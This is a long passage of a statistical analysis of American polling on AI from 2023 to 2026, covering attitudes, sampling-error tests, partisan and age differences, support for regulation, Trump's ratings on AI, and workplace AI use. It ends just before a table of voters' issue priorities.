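Bentley University and Gallup have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who said more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). From 2025 to 2026, the share who said equal amounts fell from 57% to 52%, and the share who said more good fell to 9%.

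By this measure, Americans in 2026 were about as negative as they had been three years earlier, but their trust in businesses' use of AI had risen. In 2025, 31% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, 10 points more than in 2023, according to Gallup (2025). The share fell to 27% in 2026, still about 6 points above the 2023 level.

The Napolitan News Service's surveys of registered voters show the same rise and fall. It asked whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. The figures for 2023 and July 2025 in this table follow from the changes in Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) and Napolitan News Service's *Voters Split on What AI Means for America* (2025):

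| Survey | Publication | Good | Bad | Neither or not sure | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | – | 35% | 34% | 31% | +1 |
| July 2025 | – | 48% | 28% | 24% | +20 |
| December 17–18, 2025 | December 29, 2025 | 41% | 40% | 19% | +1 |
| March 9–10, 2026 | March 11, 2026 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |

AI's reputation was thus unusually good in 2025. Quinnipiac University first asked its question about harm and good that April, and the Chicago Council's rise from 27% to 39% also starts from a 2025 survey. Because both trends start when AI was relatively popular, they may make the later decline look like the end of a long period of goodwill. In Gallup's and Napolitan's longer series, the decline looks more like a return to 2023 levels.

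Most of the decline seems to have happened between mid-2025 and early 2026. In Napolitan's surveys, nearly all of it came between July and December 2025. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)). It was 53% in September.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found little change during 2026. In its survey of February 17 to March 20, 42% of adults expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, and 17% expected it to be positive. In its survey of June 16 to July 19, slightly under 40% expected a negative impact and 18% a positive one.

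This timing means the incidents of summer 2026 and Amodei's call for a slowdown cannot explain most of the decline. They may have affected other opinions. YouGov, for example, described Americans' concerns about AI as "rising quickly" in its poll of September 18 to 21. But the answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life show no sign of a new rise in hostility.

### Which changes exceed sampling error?

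The Annenberg surveys are a good worked example because the center published everything needed for the calculation. It asked whether people would support or oppose new data centers in their area, as well as asking about AI in general. Opposition to the data centers rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in about four months.

The first survey had 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68, and the second had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. For two independent samples, the margin of error on the change is:

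margin on the change = 1.96 × √( d₁p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d₂p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here d is the design effect from weighting, p the share opposed and n the number of respondents in each survey. The first term under the root is 1.68 × 0.489 × 0.511 / 1,330, or about 0.000316. The second is 1.67 × 0.606 × 0.394 / 1,320, or about 0.000302. The square root of their sum is about 0.0249, which gives a margin of 4.9 points. The rise was almost 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

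The same method gives a margin of 4.8 points for the question about AI's impact on the country. The negative share fell by only 2.4 points, so the true change could have been a somewhat larger fall or a small rise.

In fact the two samples were not independent. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, 93% of the first group. A person who disliked data centers in March usually still disliked them in July, so an unlucky draw of unusually hostile people would affect both surveys and partly cancel out. The margin on the change is then smaller:

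margin on the change = √( m₁² + m₂² − 2r·m₁·m₂ )

In this formula, m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the two surveys and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. With margins of 3.5 points and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 3.5 points instead of 4.9. Annenberg calculated that opposition to data centers rose 12.5 points among the people it interviewed twice, with a margin of about 3.6 points. The share with a negative view of AI's impact fell 1.4 points, with a margin of 3.7, so that change could easily be due to chance.

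The next table applies the test for independent samples to the main series. Except for Annenberg's, the margins are calculated as if the earlier survey were as precise as the later one. The margins for Gallup and Napolitan do not include the effect of weighting.

| Pollster and answer | Fieldwork compared | Publication of later survey | Result | Margin on the change | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
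| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 2025 and May 4–11, 2026 | 2026 | 31% to 39% | 2.3 points | Yes |
| Napolitan: AI is bad for America | July 2025 and December 17–18, 2025 | December 29, 2025 | 28% to 40% | 4.4 points | Yes |
| Napolitan: AI is bad for America | December 17–18, 2025 and March 9–10, 2026 | March 11, 2026 | 40% to 39% | 4.4 points | No |
| Quinnipiac: more harm in daily life | By April 16, 2025 and March 19–23, 2026 | March 30, 2026 | 44% to 55% | 4.7 points | Yes |
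| Quinnipiac: more harm in daily life | March 19–23, 2026 and September 2026 | September 30, 2026 | 55% to 53% | 4.7 points | No |
| Annenberg: negative impact on the US | February 17–March 20 and June 16–July 19, 2026 | August 10, 2026 | 41.9% to 39.5% | 4.8 points | No |
| Annenberg: opposition to local data centers | February 17–March 20 and June 16–July 19, 2026 | August 10, 2026 | 48.9% to 60.6% | 4.9 points | Yes |

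Only extreme weighting would change the Gallup result. The design effect would have to be about 12 for the margin of error to reach 8 points.

### Concern since 2021 and the change among young adults

Pew Research Center has the longest series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results:

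| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the rise in concern happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. Since then, the share has stayed between 50% and 52%. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and if the previous survey's margin was similar, the margin on the change between them is about 2.5 points. The 2-point increase from 2025 to 2026 could therefore be due to chance.

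Pew dropped its description of AI from the wording after 2021, but this probably did not cause the rise in concern. Concern was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, and the 14-point jump came later, between two surveys with the same wording.

Pew's flat trend after 2023 is compatible with Gallup's fall and rise because the two questions measure different things. Someone can stay more worried than excited about AI while changing their mind about whether it has done more harm than good so far.

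The flat total also hides large changes among age groups, which Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports separately. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
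| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, changes that roughly canceled out. Margins of error for age groups are wide. If 400 respondents in each survey were under 30, the margin on a change in that group would be about 7 points before weighting. That group's 16-point rise since 2024 is clearly larger than this, but its 8-point rise in the last year is borderline.

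Gallup found a similar split. Among adults under 30, the share who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. By 2025, young adults were more negative than in 2023, while Americans as a whole were still less negative.

Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of US adults, so the 2026 share among people aged 30 and over must have been about (39 − 0.2 × 47) / 0.8 = 37%. The same calculation gives roughly 43% for 2023 and 30% for 2025. The older group was more negative in 2026 than in 2025 but still less negative than in 2023, while adults under 30 were 17 points more negative than in 2023.

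Annenberg's surveys do not show young adults turning further against AI during 2026. The share of under-30s who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 53% to 47% between its two surveys. But with 222 and 213 young respondents, the margin of error on that change is about 12 points, so the true share could have risen or fallen.

Worry about jobs has increased more consistently than general hostility to AI. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in Gallup's surveys between 2025 and 2026, and from 64% to 71% in Pew's between 2024 and 2026. Quinnipiac found a rise from 56% to 70% in less than a year. In Napolitan's surveys, concern that AI will take American workers' jobs rose from 70% in July 2025 to 77% that December. The share expecting fewer jobs rose especially sharply among people under 30, by 13 points in Gallup's surveys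 and 12 points in Pew's.

### Did AI become more popular in October?

Navigator Research results published on October 20 showed that opinion moved in the other direction shortly before the midterms. In September 2026, 42% of Americans had a favorable view of AI and 51% an unfavorable one. From October 1 to 5, the shares were 46% and 45%, so net favorability rose from −9 to +1.

Testing a change in net favorability takes a different formula, because a person who switches from unfavorable to favorable changes it twice over:

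margin on net favorability = 1.96 × √( (f + u − (f − u)²) / n )

Here f and u are the favorable and unfavorable shares. Assuming 1,000 respondents in each survey, the margin is about 5.9 points both times, and the margin on the change is about 8.4, which is smaller than the 10-point rise. But weighting as heavy as Annenberg's would increase the margin on the change to almost 11 points, slightly more than the rise. The 6-point fall in unfavorable views alone would barely exceed its weighted margin of 5.7. So there may have been a real improvement, but the evidence is not strong.

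In Navigator's survey, net favorability rose by more in some groups than the 10 points it rose overall. It rose by 22 points among men aged 55 and over, from −10 to +12, and by 16 points among Republicans, from −1 to +15. If Republicans were about 45% of the sample, they account for roughly 7 of the 10 points. But these groups are small, and when many small groups are compared, some of the largest changes are usually due to chance.

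The September result may also have been the unusual one. In December 2025, net favorability was +10 among older men and +17 among Republicans, almost the same as in October 2026. In Navigator Research's earlier report on AI and data centers, 49% of all Americans had a favorable view. These figures fit either a temporary dip during the September warnings followed by a partial recovery, or a September sample that happened to contain too many critics.

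The October survey doesn't show that Americans had come to like AI more, since its 46% favorable share is no higher than the earlier 49%. Even a rise in favorability would be weak evidence about whether people still wanted AI to slow down.

### New critics, stronger critics or former don't-knows?

The negative share can grow because supporters or neutral people become critics, or because people without an opinion form a negative one. Existing critics can also become more hostile, but this doesn't change the negative share and shows up only in polls that measure how strongly people feel.

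A good part of the change in Quinnipiac's surveys came from people forming an opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share answering "more harm" rose 11 points, while the share answering "more good" fell 4 and the share with no opinion fell 7, from 18% to 11%. In the simplest case, 7 of the 11 points came from people who had no opinion before and 4 from people who had expected more good. The actual shifts were probably more complicated, since some people must have switched in each direction.

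Another Quinnipiac question shows this more clearly. The share who thought that the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. In both surveys only 5% thought they did, so very few people can have abandoned that view.

But in Napolitan's surveys, both positive and negative views of AI became more common. The share of voters who called AI neither good nor bad or weren't sure fell from 31% in June 2023 to 22% in March 2026, while the share who called it good rose 4 points and the share who called it bad rose 5.

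Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Gallup respondents saying AI does "equal amounts of harm and good" fell 5 points, while the share saying "more good than harm" fell about 3. Many of those who newly said AI does more harm than good had therefore probably been ambivalent rather than enthusiastic. In the Chicago Council's survey, support fell while the undecided share barely changed, so former supporters probably made up more of the new opponents there.

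The best evidence that feelings have grown stronger comes from questions about data centers. In Annenberg's surveys, strong opposition to a local data center rose from 31% to 44%, while moderate opposition fell from 18% to 16%. Support fell by 7 points and "neither" by 5. The overall shares are consistent with some moderate opponents becoming strong ones while new moderate opponents replaced them, but also with many people moving straight from support or indifference to strong opposition.

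Views of AI itself barely changed. The share expecting it to have a "very negative" impact on the country was 22% in the first Annenberg survey and 21% in the second. A data center may raise a town's electricity bills, and people can become angrier about that without changing their view of AI.

Young adults' distrust of businesses is a less certain case. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year, while the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%. Both times, about 40% were in between. As with data centers, the totals don't show how many people moved one step toward distrust and how many moved two.

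Following the same people over time can separate these possibilities, and Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answers perfectly predicted the second. The first answers therefore account for only about 41% of the variation in the second (0.64 squared). Many people evidently gave a different answer four months later, but the changes nearly canceled out. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have hesitated between "equal" and "somewhat negative" both times.

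### After the election

It is still unclear whether the autumn findings held after the election. On November 5, two days after the vote, YouGov published *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). It resembles Ipsos's October question about whether AI is good or bad for society, but the wording and panel differ, so the two do not form a trend. The YouGov question also does not cover slowing AI or building superintelligence.

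Roser's November 16 comparison of five surveys also uses only pre-election data, since the most recent survey ended on October 13. Quinnipiac's and Pew's 2026 results give some reason to expect that negative views persisted, because they hardly changed from each pollster's previous survey even when AI was in the news. But Navigator's surveys suggest that favorability could move by several points within a month. For opinion on the pace of AI, the most direct test would be to repeat AP-NORC's late-September question.

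## Party differences, support for regulation and trust in government

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do. In the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap between the parties was about as wide in the AP-NORC poll a week later, where Labow reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

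The gap seems to be recent. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In earlier surveys, going back to 2021, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. This may have changed because many people take cues from their party's leaders, and Donald Trump spent 2026 promoting AI alongside AI company executives. But the 2026 polls asked different questions from Pew's, so they can't show when Democrats became the more worried party.

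### Who is most worried?

Party results are less precise than national ones. For a May 2026 poll of 1,271 adults, Ipsos (2026) published a margin of 2.8 points for the whole sample, 5.0 for Republicans and 5.5 for Democrats. The margin on the gap between the parties would be √(5.0² + 5.5²), or about 7.4 points. The gaps of 24 and 22 points in the YouGov and AP-NORC polls are much too large to be chance. The 8-point gap between Democrats and independents in YouGov's poll could more easily be chance.

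Independents don't always fall between the two parties in their views of AI. In Fox News' April poll, Balara found that 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable opinion of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favorable one. The 3-point difference between independents and Democrats is well within the margin of error.

Democrats are also more worried than Republicans about their own jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early-2026 survey, 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were very or somewhat worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. Those shares include people who said they weren't working, who made up 27% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans. Excluding them, about 51% of Democrats (37/73) and about 31% of Republicans (21/67) were worried.

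Polls agree less about sex and age. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 57% of men had a favorable view of AI, including 63% of men under 55. Among women, 41% had a favorable view and 48% an unfavorable one. Fox's April poll also found women without a college degree especially negative, with 60% unfavorable. But in NBC's poll, AI's net favorability among men under 35 was −44. Navigator's group includes men aged 35 to 54, who may like AI much more than younger men do, and NBC offered a neutral answer. Even so, the two results are too far apart to safely describe young men as either the most favorable group or the least.

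Young adults' negative views of AI don't necessarily make them more eager for regulation. In a Fox News (2026) poll from May 15 to 18, 69% of voters under 30 considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Young people may expect less from government, or they may dislike AI for reasons that regulation wouldn't change, such as its effect on art or schoolwork. The earlier estimate from Navigator's October figures suggests that people who rarely use AI also have more negative views of it.

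### Divisions inside the parties

The Chicago Council's July survey found larger differences within the Democratic Party than between the two parties. El Baz and Bach reported that 60% of Democrats, 51% of independents and 45% of Republicans thought there was too little regulation of advanced technologies like AI. The share was 70% among liberal Democrats and 43% among moderate and conservative Democrats. It was 40% among Republicans who support Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement and 54% among other Republicans.

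Moderate and conservative Democrats were closer to MAGA Republicans than to liberal Democrats. They were also 11 points less likely than non-MAGA Republicans to want more regulation, though that gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce in groups this small.

The share of Republicans who support MAGA, m, can be calculated from the averages: 40m + 54(1 − m) = 45, so m = 9/14, or about 64%. If the survey had about 2,150 respondents and 30% were Republicans, about 415 would be MAGA supporters and 230 would be other Republicans. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 8 points, so the 14-point gap is probably real.

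Trump's voters also disagree with his hands-off approach. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), from May, only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow. Those two options are quite different, since broad principles could be close to the voluntary commitments Trump later announced.

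### What do Americans want the government to do?

In the Chicago Council's survey, 52% of all Americans said there was too little AI regulation, 16% said about enough and 15% said too much. The other 16% or so didn't know enough to say, down from 37% in 2025. Many people seem to have formed an opinion on regulation within a year, though the share who felt unable to weigh AI's benefits against its risks barely changed.

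*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on its early-2026 survey, found that an even larger majority, 65%, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held that view. The Council's survey made it easy to answer "I don't know", which may explain most of the difference, since its figure among the 83% who gave an opinion is 63% (52 / 83). The Council also asked about "advanced technologies like AI" rather than AI alone.

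The Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30 measured support for a specific rule. It found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who called it very important.

The question about standards is the stronger evidence because it mentions a drawback. When Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about the pace of development, 77% said they should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated. Since 86% supported safety standards, at least 9% of adults supported them without choosing a slowdown or a stop. These adults apparently accept slower progress as a side effect of safety rules without wanting it for its own sake.

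Distrust of the companies is probably part of the reason. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Someone who doesn't trust those leaders is unlikely to want them to judge the safety of their own products.

Other consequences of regulation might weaken support more than slower development does. In April, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) tested the most common argument against strict rules, that China would take the lead. A majority of voters still preferred stricter rules, even if that meant potentially giving up the American lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. The Napolitan News Service found a narrower margin in March, when 43% of registered voters saw light regulation as the greater risk and 33% saw strict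 regulation as the greater risk.

In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers should be extremely or very important priorities for the government. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on these goals and on promoting technological innovation, but they differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the answers don't show what they would give up if, for example, protecting jobs meant less innovation.

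### The October Reuters/Ipsos poll

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, just before the midterms, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Among all registered voters, 57% said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

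The six-day poll ended on October 5, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). A third of Republicans criticized the administration. Sixty-two percent of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, and 57% opposed letting the US government use AI to choose military targets, up from 49% in August 2025.

Even more voters in the poll, 84%, considered AI a threat to American workers. The figures were 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. But voters could name all four as threats, so the ranking doesn't show which one they most want the government to deal with.

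The parties were further apart on data centers. Among voters, 56% supported limits on construction, including 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans. Republicans are less tolerant of data centers when they are close to home. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 52% of Republicans opposed building one in their community and 18% supported it. Some Republicans may want data centers built elsewhere, or may prefer to let towns decide.

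### Who paid for the "safety first" survey?

An online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16 found an even larger majority for caution. Asked what they prioritize most when it comes to AI, 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% were not sure. The parties were unusually close, with 80% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans choosing safety.

The published results, *Trump and AI* (2026), don't name a sponsor or polling company. Their layout and sample description closely match toplines from the AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute (*AI Principles*, 2026) and the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025). The AI Policy Institute's June poll also had the same number of respondents. One polling company may have worked for all three organizations, which would explain the resemblance, but it could also have had a fourth client, so the sponsor remains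 unknown.

If the sponsor was one of these groups, it had an interest in a high number for safety, and the question made one easier to get by mentioning no downside. The 76% is still believable as a measure of which word people prefer, but it is weaker evidence of support for any particular law than Quinnipiac's 86%, which came from a question about a requirement and its likely effect on development.

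In a survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, about 750 Republican voters were asked how the government should approach risky AI systems (ARI, 2026). Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither". The question favored regulation because it had no option for lighter rules, so a Republican who wanted them had to reject both proposals. A separate question about independent audits was more balanced, and 85% supported them while 7% were opposed.

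This table brings together the party results on risk, pace and regulation:

| Pollster | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council | July 10–21, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | Americans | Too little regulation | 60% | 51% | 45% |
| Unknown sponsor | September 15–16, 2026 | 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety before innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% |
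| The Economist and YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | September 2026 | Adults | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | – | 54% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | September 30–October 5, 2026 | October 7, 2026 | Registered voters | Stricter regulation | 80% | – | 61% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | September 30–October 5, 2026 | October 7, 2026 | Registered voters | Limits on data centers | 69% | 55% | 43% |

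### How do Americans rate Trump on AI?

More Americans disapproved than approved of Trump's handling of AI in every autumn poll that asked. AP-NORC found the highest disapproval, with 67% disapproving and 31% approving. Navigator Research found 52% disapproving and 33% approving in October. In the September UMass Poll, 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points from March. In November, after the election, Reuters and Ipsos found that 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

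Much of the variation comes from how many people took no side. The last column leaves them out:

| Pollster | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | Positive | Negative | Neither | Positive among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass | – | September 14, 2026 | 1,000 Americans | 23% | 57% | 20% | 29% |
| Unknown sponsor | September 15–16, 2026 | 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 19% | 52% | 29% | 27% |
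| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 31% | 67% | 2% | 32% |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | Americans | 33% | 52% | 15% | 39% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | November 2026 | By November 18, 2026 | Registered voters | 26% | 56% | 18% | 32% |

In the September 15–16 survey, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. The low approval mostly reflected uncertainty, since 42% were not sure and 18% disapproved. Trump had rejected a slowdown two days before the survey began, and many of his supporters may not have followed the debate.

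Among Republicans, 73% put safety first and 42% thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% (73 + 42 − 100) thought his priority differed from their own. Only 28% thought he put safety first.

In the Wall Street Journal's September poll, just 7% of respondents trusted Trump's leadership on regulating AI. That is too low to be an ordinary approval rating, since Republicans alone would account for 13% if they made up a third of the sample and 40% of them approved of his AI policy. The Journal may have asked respondents to choose among several leaders or institutions, or the 7% may include only those who expressed the most trust. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that 93% of Americans disapprove of his AI policy.

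Trump has argued that AI needs little formal regulation. In September he wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "strong and smart" president, and he described his agreement with technology leaders on voluntary safeguards as "morally binding" (EconoTimes). The companies' commitments included independent audits, but the agreement specified no consequences for breaking them, 商傳媒 reported. Voluntary audits fall short of the required standards that 86% supported in Quinnipiac's poll.

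### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Trump's poor ratings have not given Democrats a clear lead on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party and 39% said neither could be trusted. NBC's poll from early 2026 had a similar result, with 20% of registered voters preferring Republicans and 19% Democrats, according to The Greek Courier (2026). Another 33% said neither party was good at dealing with AI, and 24% said the two were about the same.

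| Pollster | Fieldwork | Publication | Population and sample size | Democrats | Republicans | Neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February 27–March 3, 2026 | March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 33% |
| Fox News | April 17–20, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | – |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 39% |
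| Navigator Research | October 1–5, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | Americans | 32% | 23% | 44%, including unsure |

Fox's figures are much higher because nearly everyone chose a party. People who trust neither party on AI probably chose the one they usually prefer. The Democrats' 5-point lead is smaller than its margin of error, about 6 points by the formula for net favorability.

Democrats' 9-point lead in the Navigator poll is probably too large to be chance. But the poll offered "Trump and Republicans" as the alternative, and Trump's name may have put off people who would have chosen the Republican Party alone. The largest group on AI, at 44%, trusted neither side or was unsure. That share was 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

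Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, reported that 51% of adults in a Pew survey from July 6 to 12 agreed with neither party on AI policy. On economic policy, 37% agreed with Democrats and 36% with Republicans, so at most 27% agreed with neither. The parties are about even on both issues, but each has more support on the economy.

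### Why does agreement on regulation help neither party?

Support for stricter AI regulation doesn't distinguish Democratic voters from Republican voters very well. If a poll had equal numbers of each, and 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, 43% of the supporters (61 / 141) would be Republicans. Most of them have other reasons to vote Republican, and would need to believe Democrats would do better on AI before the issue could change their vote.

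Neither party has given voters much evidence of what it would do about AI, although both Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump, have called for federal action. Congress had passed no AI regulation by early October, and voters criticized it almost as often as they criticized the administration.

Agreement also weakens when pollsters ask about details. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025). In Fox's May 2026 poll, 51% wanted the US to coordinate regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favored coordination, while 6 in 10 Republicans favored acting alone. A party that proposed a specific law would have to settle these questions and would lose some supporters of "stricter regulation"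 in general.

Many Americans also doubt that the government can regulate AI well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that two-thirds didn't expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Democratic voters want regulation more than Republican voters do, but they now have less faith in the government to carry it out, perhaps because Trump leads it. Under a Democratic president, confidence might rise among Democrats and fall among Republicans.

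Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on AI are still less fixed than their opinions on older issues. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled several issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, according to The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. That 65-point gap is wide, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In both parties, 22% said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, roughly twice the share who said so about the economy. In a statement quoted by the Miami Herald (2026), political scientist Matt Levendusky said bipartisan concern offers "real potential rewards to either party" that can persuade the public its approach is right.

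## Behavior: use of AI, voting priorities and election results

More Americans are using AI even as more say it does harm. The share of US employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 46% in late 2025 to 53% by August 2026, according to Gallup. The share of adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good also rose, by 8 points from 2025 to 2026.

### How many people use AI?

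Gallup asks employees every quarter how often they use AI in their jobs. The first two rows of this table come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026):

| Fieldwork | Publication | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–19, 2026 | 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
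| Second quarter of 2026 | By July 21, 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | By November 16, 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The increases are small but probably real. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February. If the August sample was as large, the margin of error on the change between the two surveys would be about 0.9 points before weighting.

These percentages are shares of employees. About 6 in 10 US adults have a job, so the 53% is roughly a third of all adults (0.6 × 0.53), and the 16% who use AI daily at work are about a tenth. Daily use is highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and is no higher than 17% in the other seven industries Gallup lists.

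Many people who use AI at work have saved little time with it so far. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reported on a survey of 38,375 adults from the summer of 2026. It found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month, which is between Gallup's figures for yearly and weekly use. A third of workers used it that often and said it saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9% reported saving eight hours or more, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

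Use is higher when personal use is included. Navigator Research's survey of October 1 to 5 found that 56% of Americans used AI weekly, up 7 points since December 2025, while 22% never used it. Among those who used it at all, 92% did so for personal reasons.

### Why would someone use AI and want it slowed?

Two polls imply that most Americans who think AI is developing too fast also use it. In AP-NORC's late-September poll, 64% of adults said "too fast", and a few days later only 22% told Navigator that they never use AI. Even if that entire 22% thought AI was developing too fast, that would leave 42% of adults (64 − 22), or about two-thirds of those who said "too fast", who use it at least occasionally.

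Using AI is consistent with wanting to slow its development. A slowdown would delay future models but leave today's chatbots in place, so someone who likes their current tools could support it and keep using them.

Refusing to use AI would also do almost nothing to slow it. An employee who saves three hours a week with a chatbot would lose that time by stopping and might fall behind colleagues who keep using it, while AI companies would continue at the same speed. Slowing AI would take a law or an agreement between companies, and a person who wants that can sensibly use the product in the meantime.

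Some people have little choice about using AI. In August, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organization had integrated AI into its work. Software companies also add AI to products that people already have. In a July poll of the likely electorate by Echelon Insights for the news site Puck, 58% of AI users had used Google's Gemini in the past week and 49% had used ChatGPT (Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026)). Gemini may lead partly because Google built it into its search engine.

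In the same poll, 48% of likely voters used AI often or sometimes, but only 38% thought it would be more helpful than harmful for humanity. At least 10% therefore used it fairly regularly without expecting it to do more good than harm. In Navigator's survey, about 16% of all Americans used AI despite viewing it unfavorably (35% of the 45% who held that view).

The usage figures are still evidence against the stronger claim that most Americans reject AI altogether. People who use a chatbot every week presumably find it useful and might object if the government took it away. This fits the polls in which slowing AI was more popular than stopping it.

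### How much did AI matter to voters?

Very few voters considered AI the country's biggest problem in the months before the midterms. Echelon Insights gave voters a list of 16 issues and asked them to choose the biggest one facing the country, then the second biggest. The April results are from Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026):

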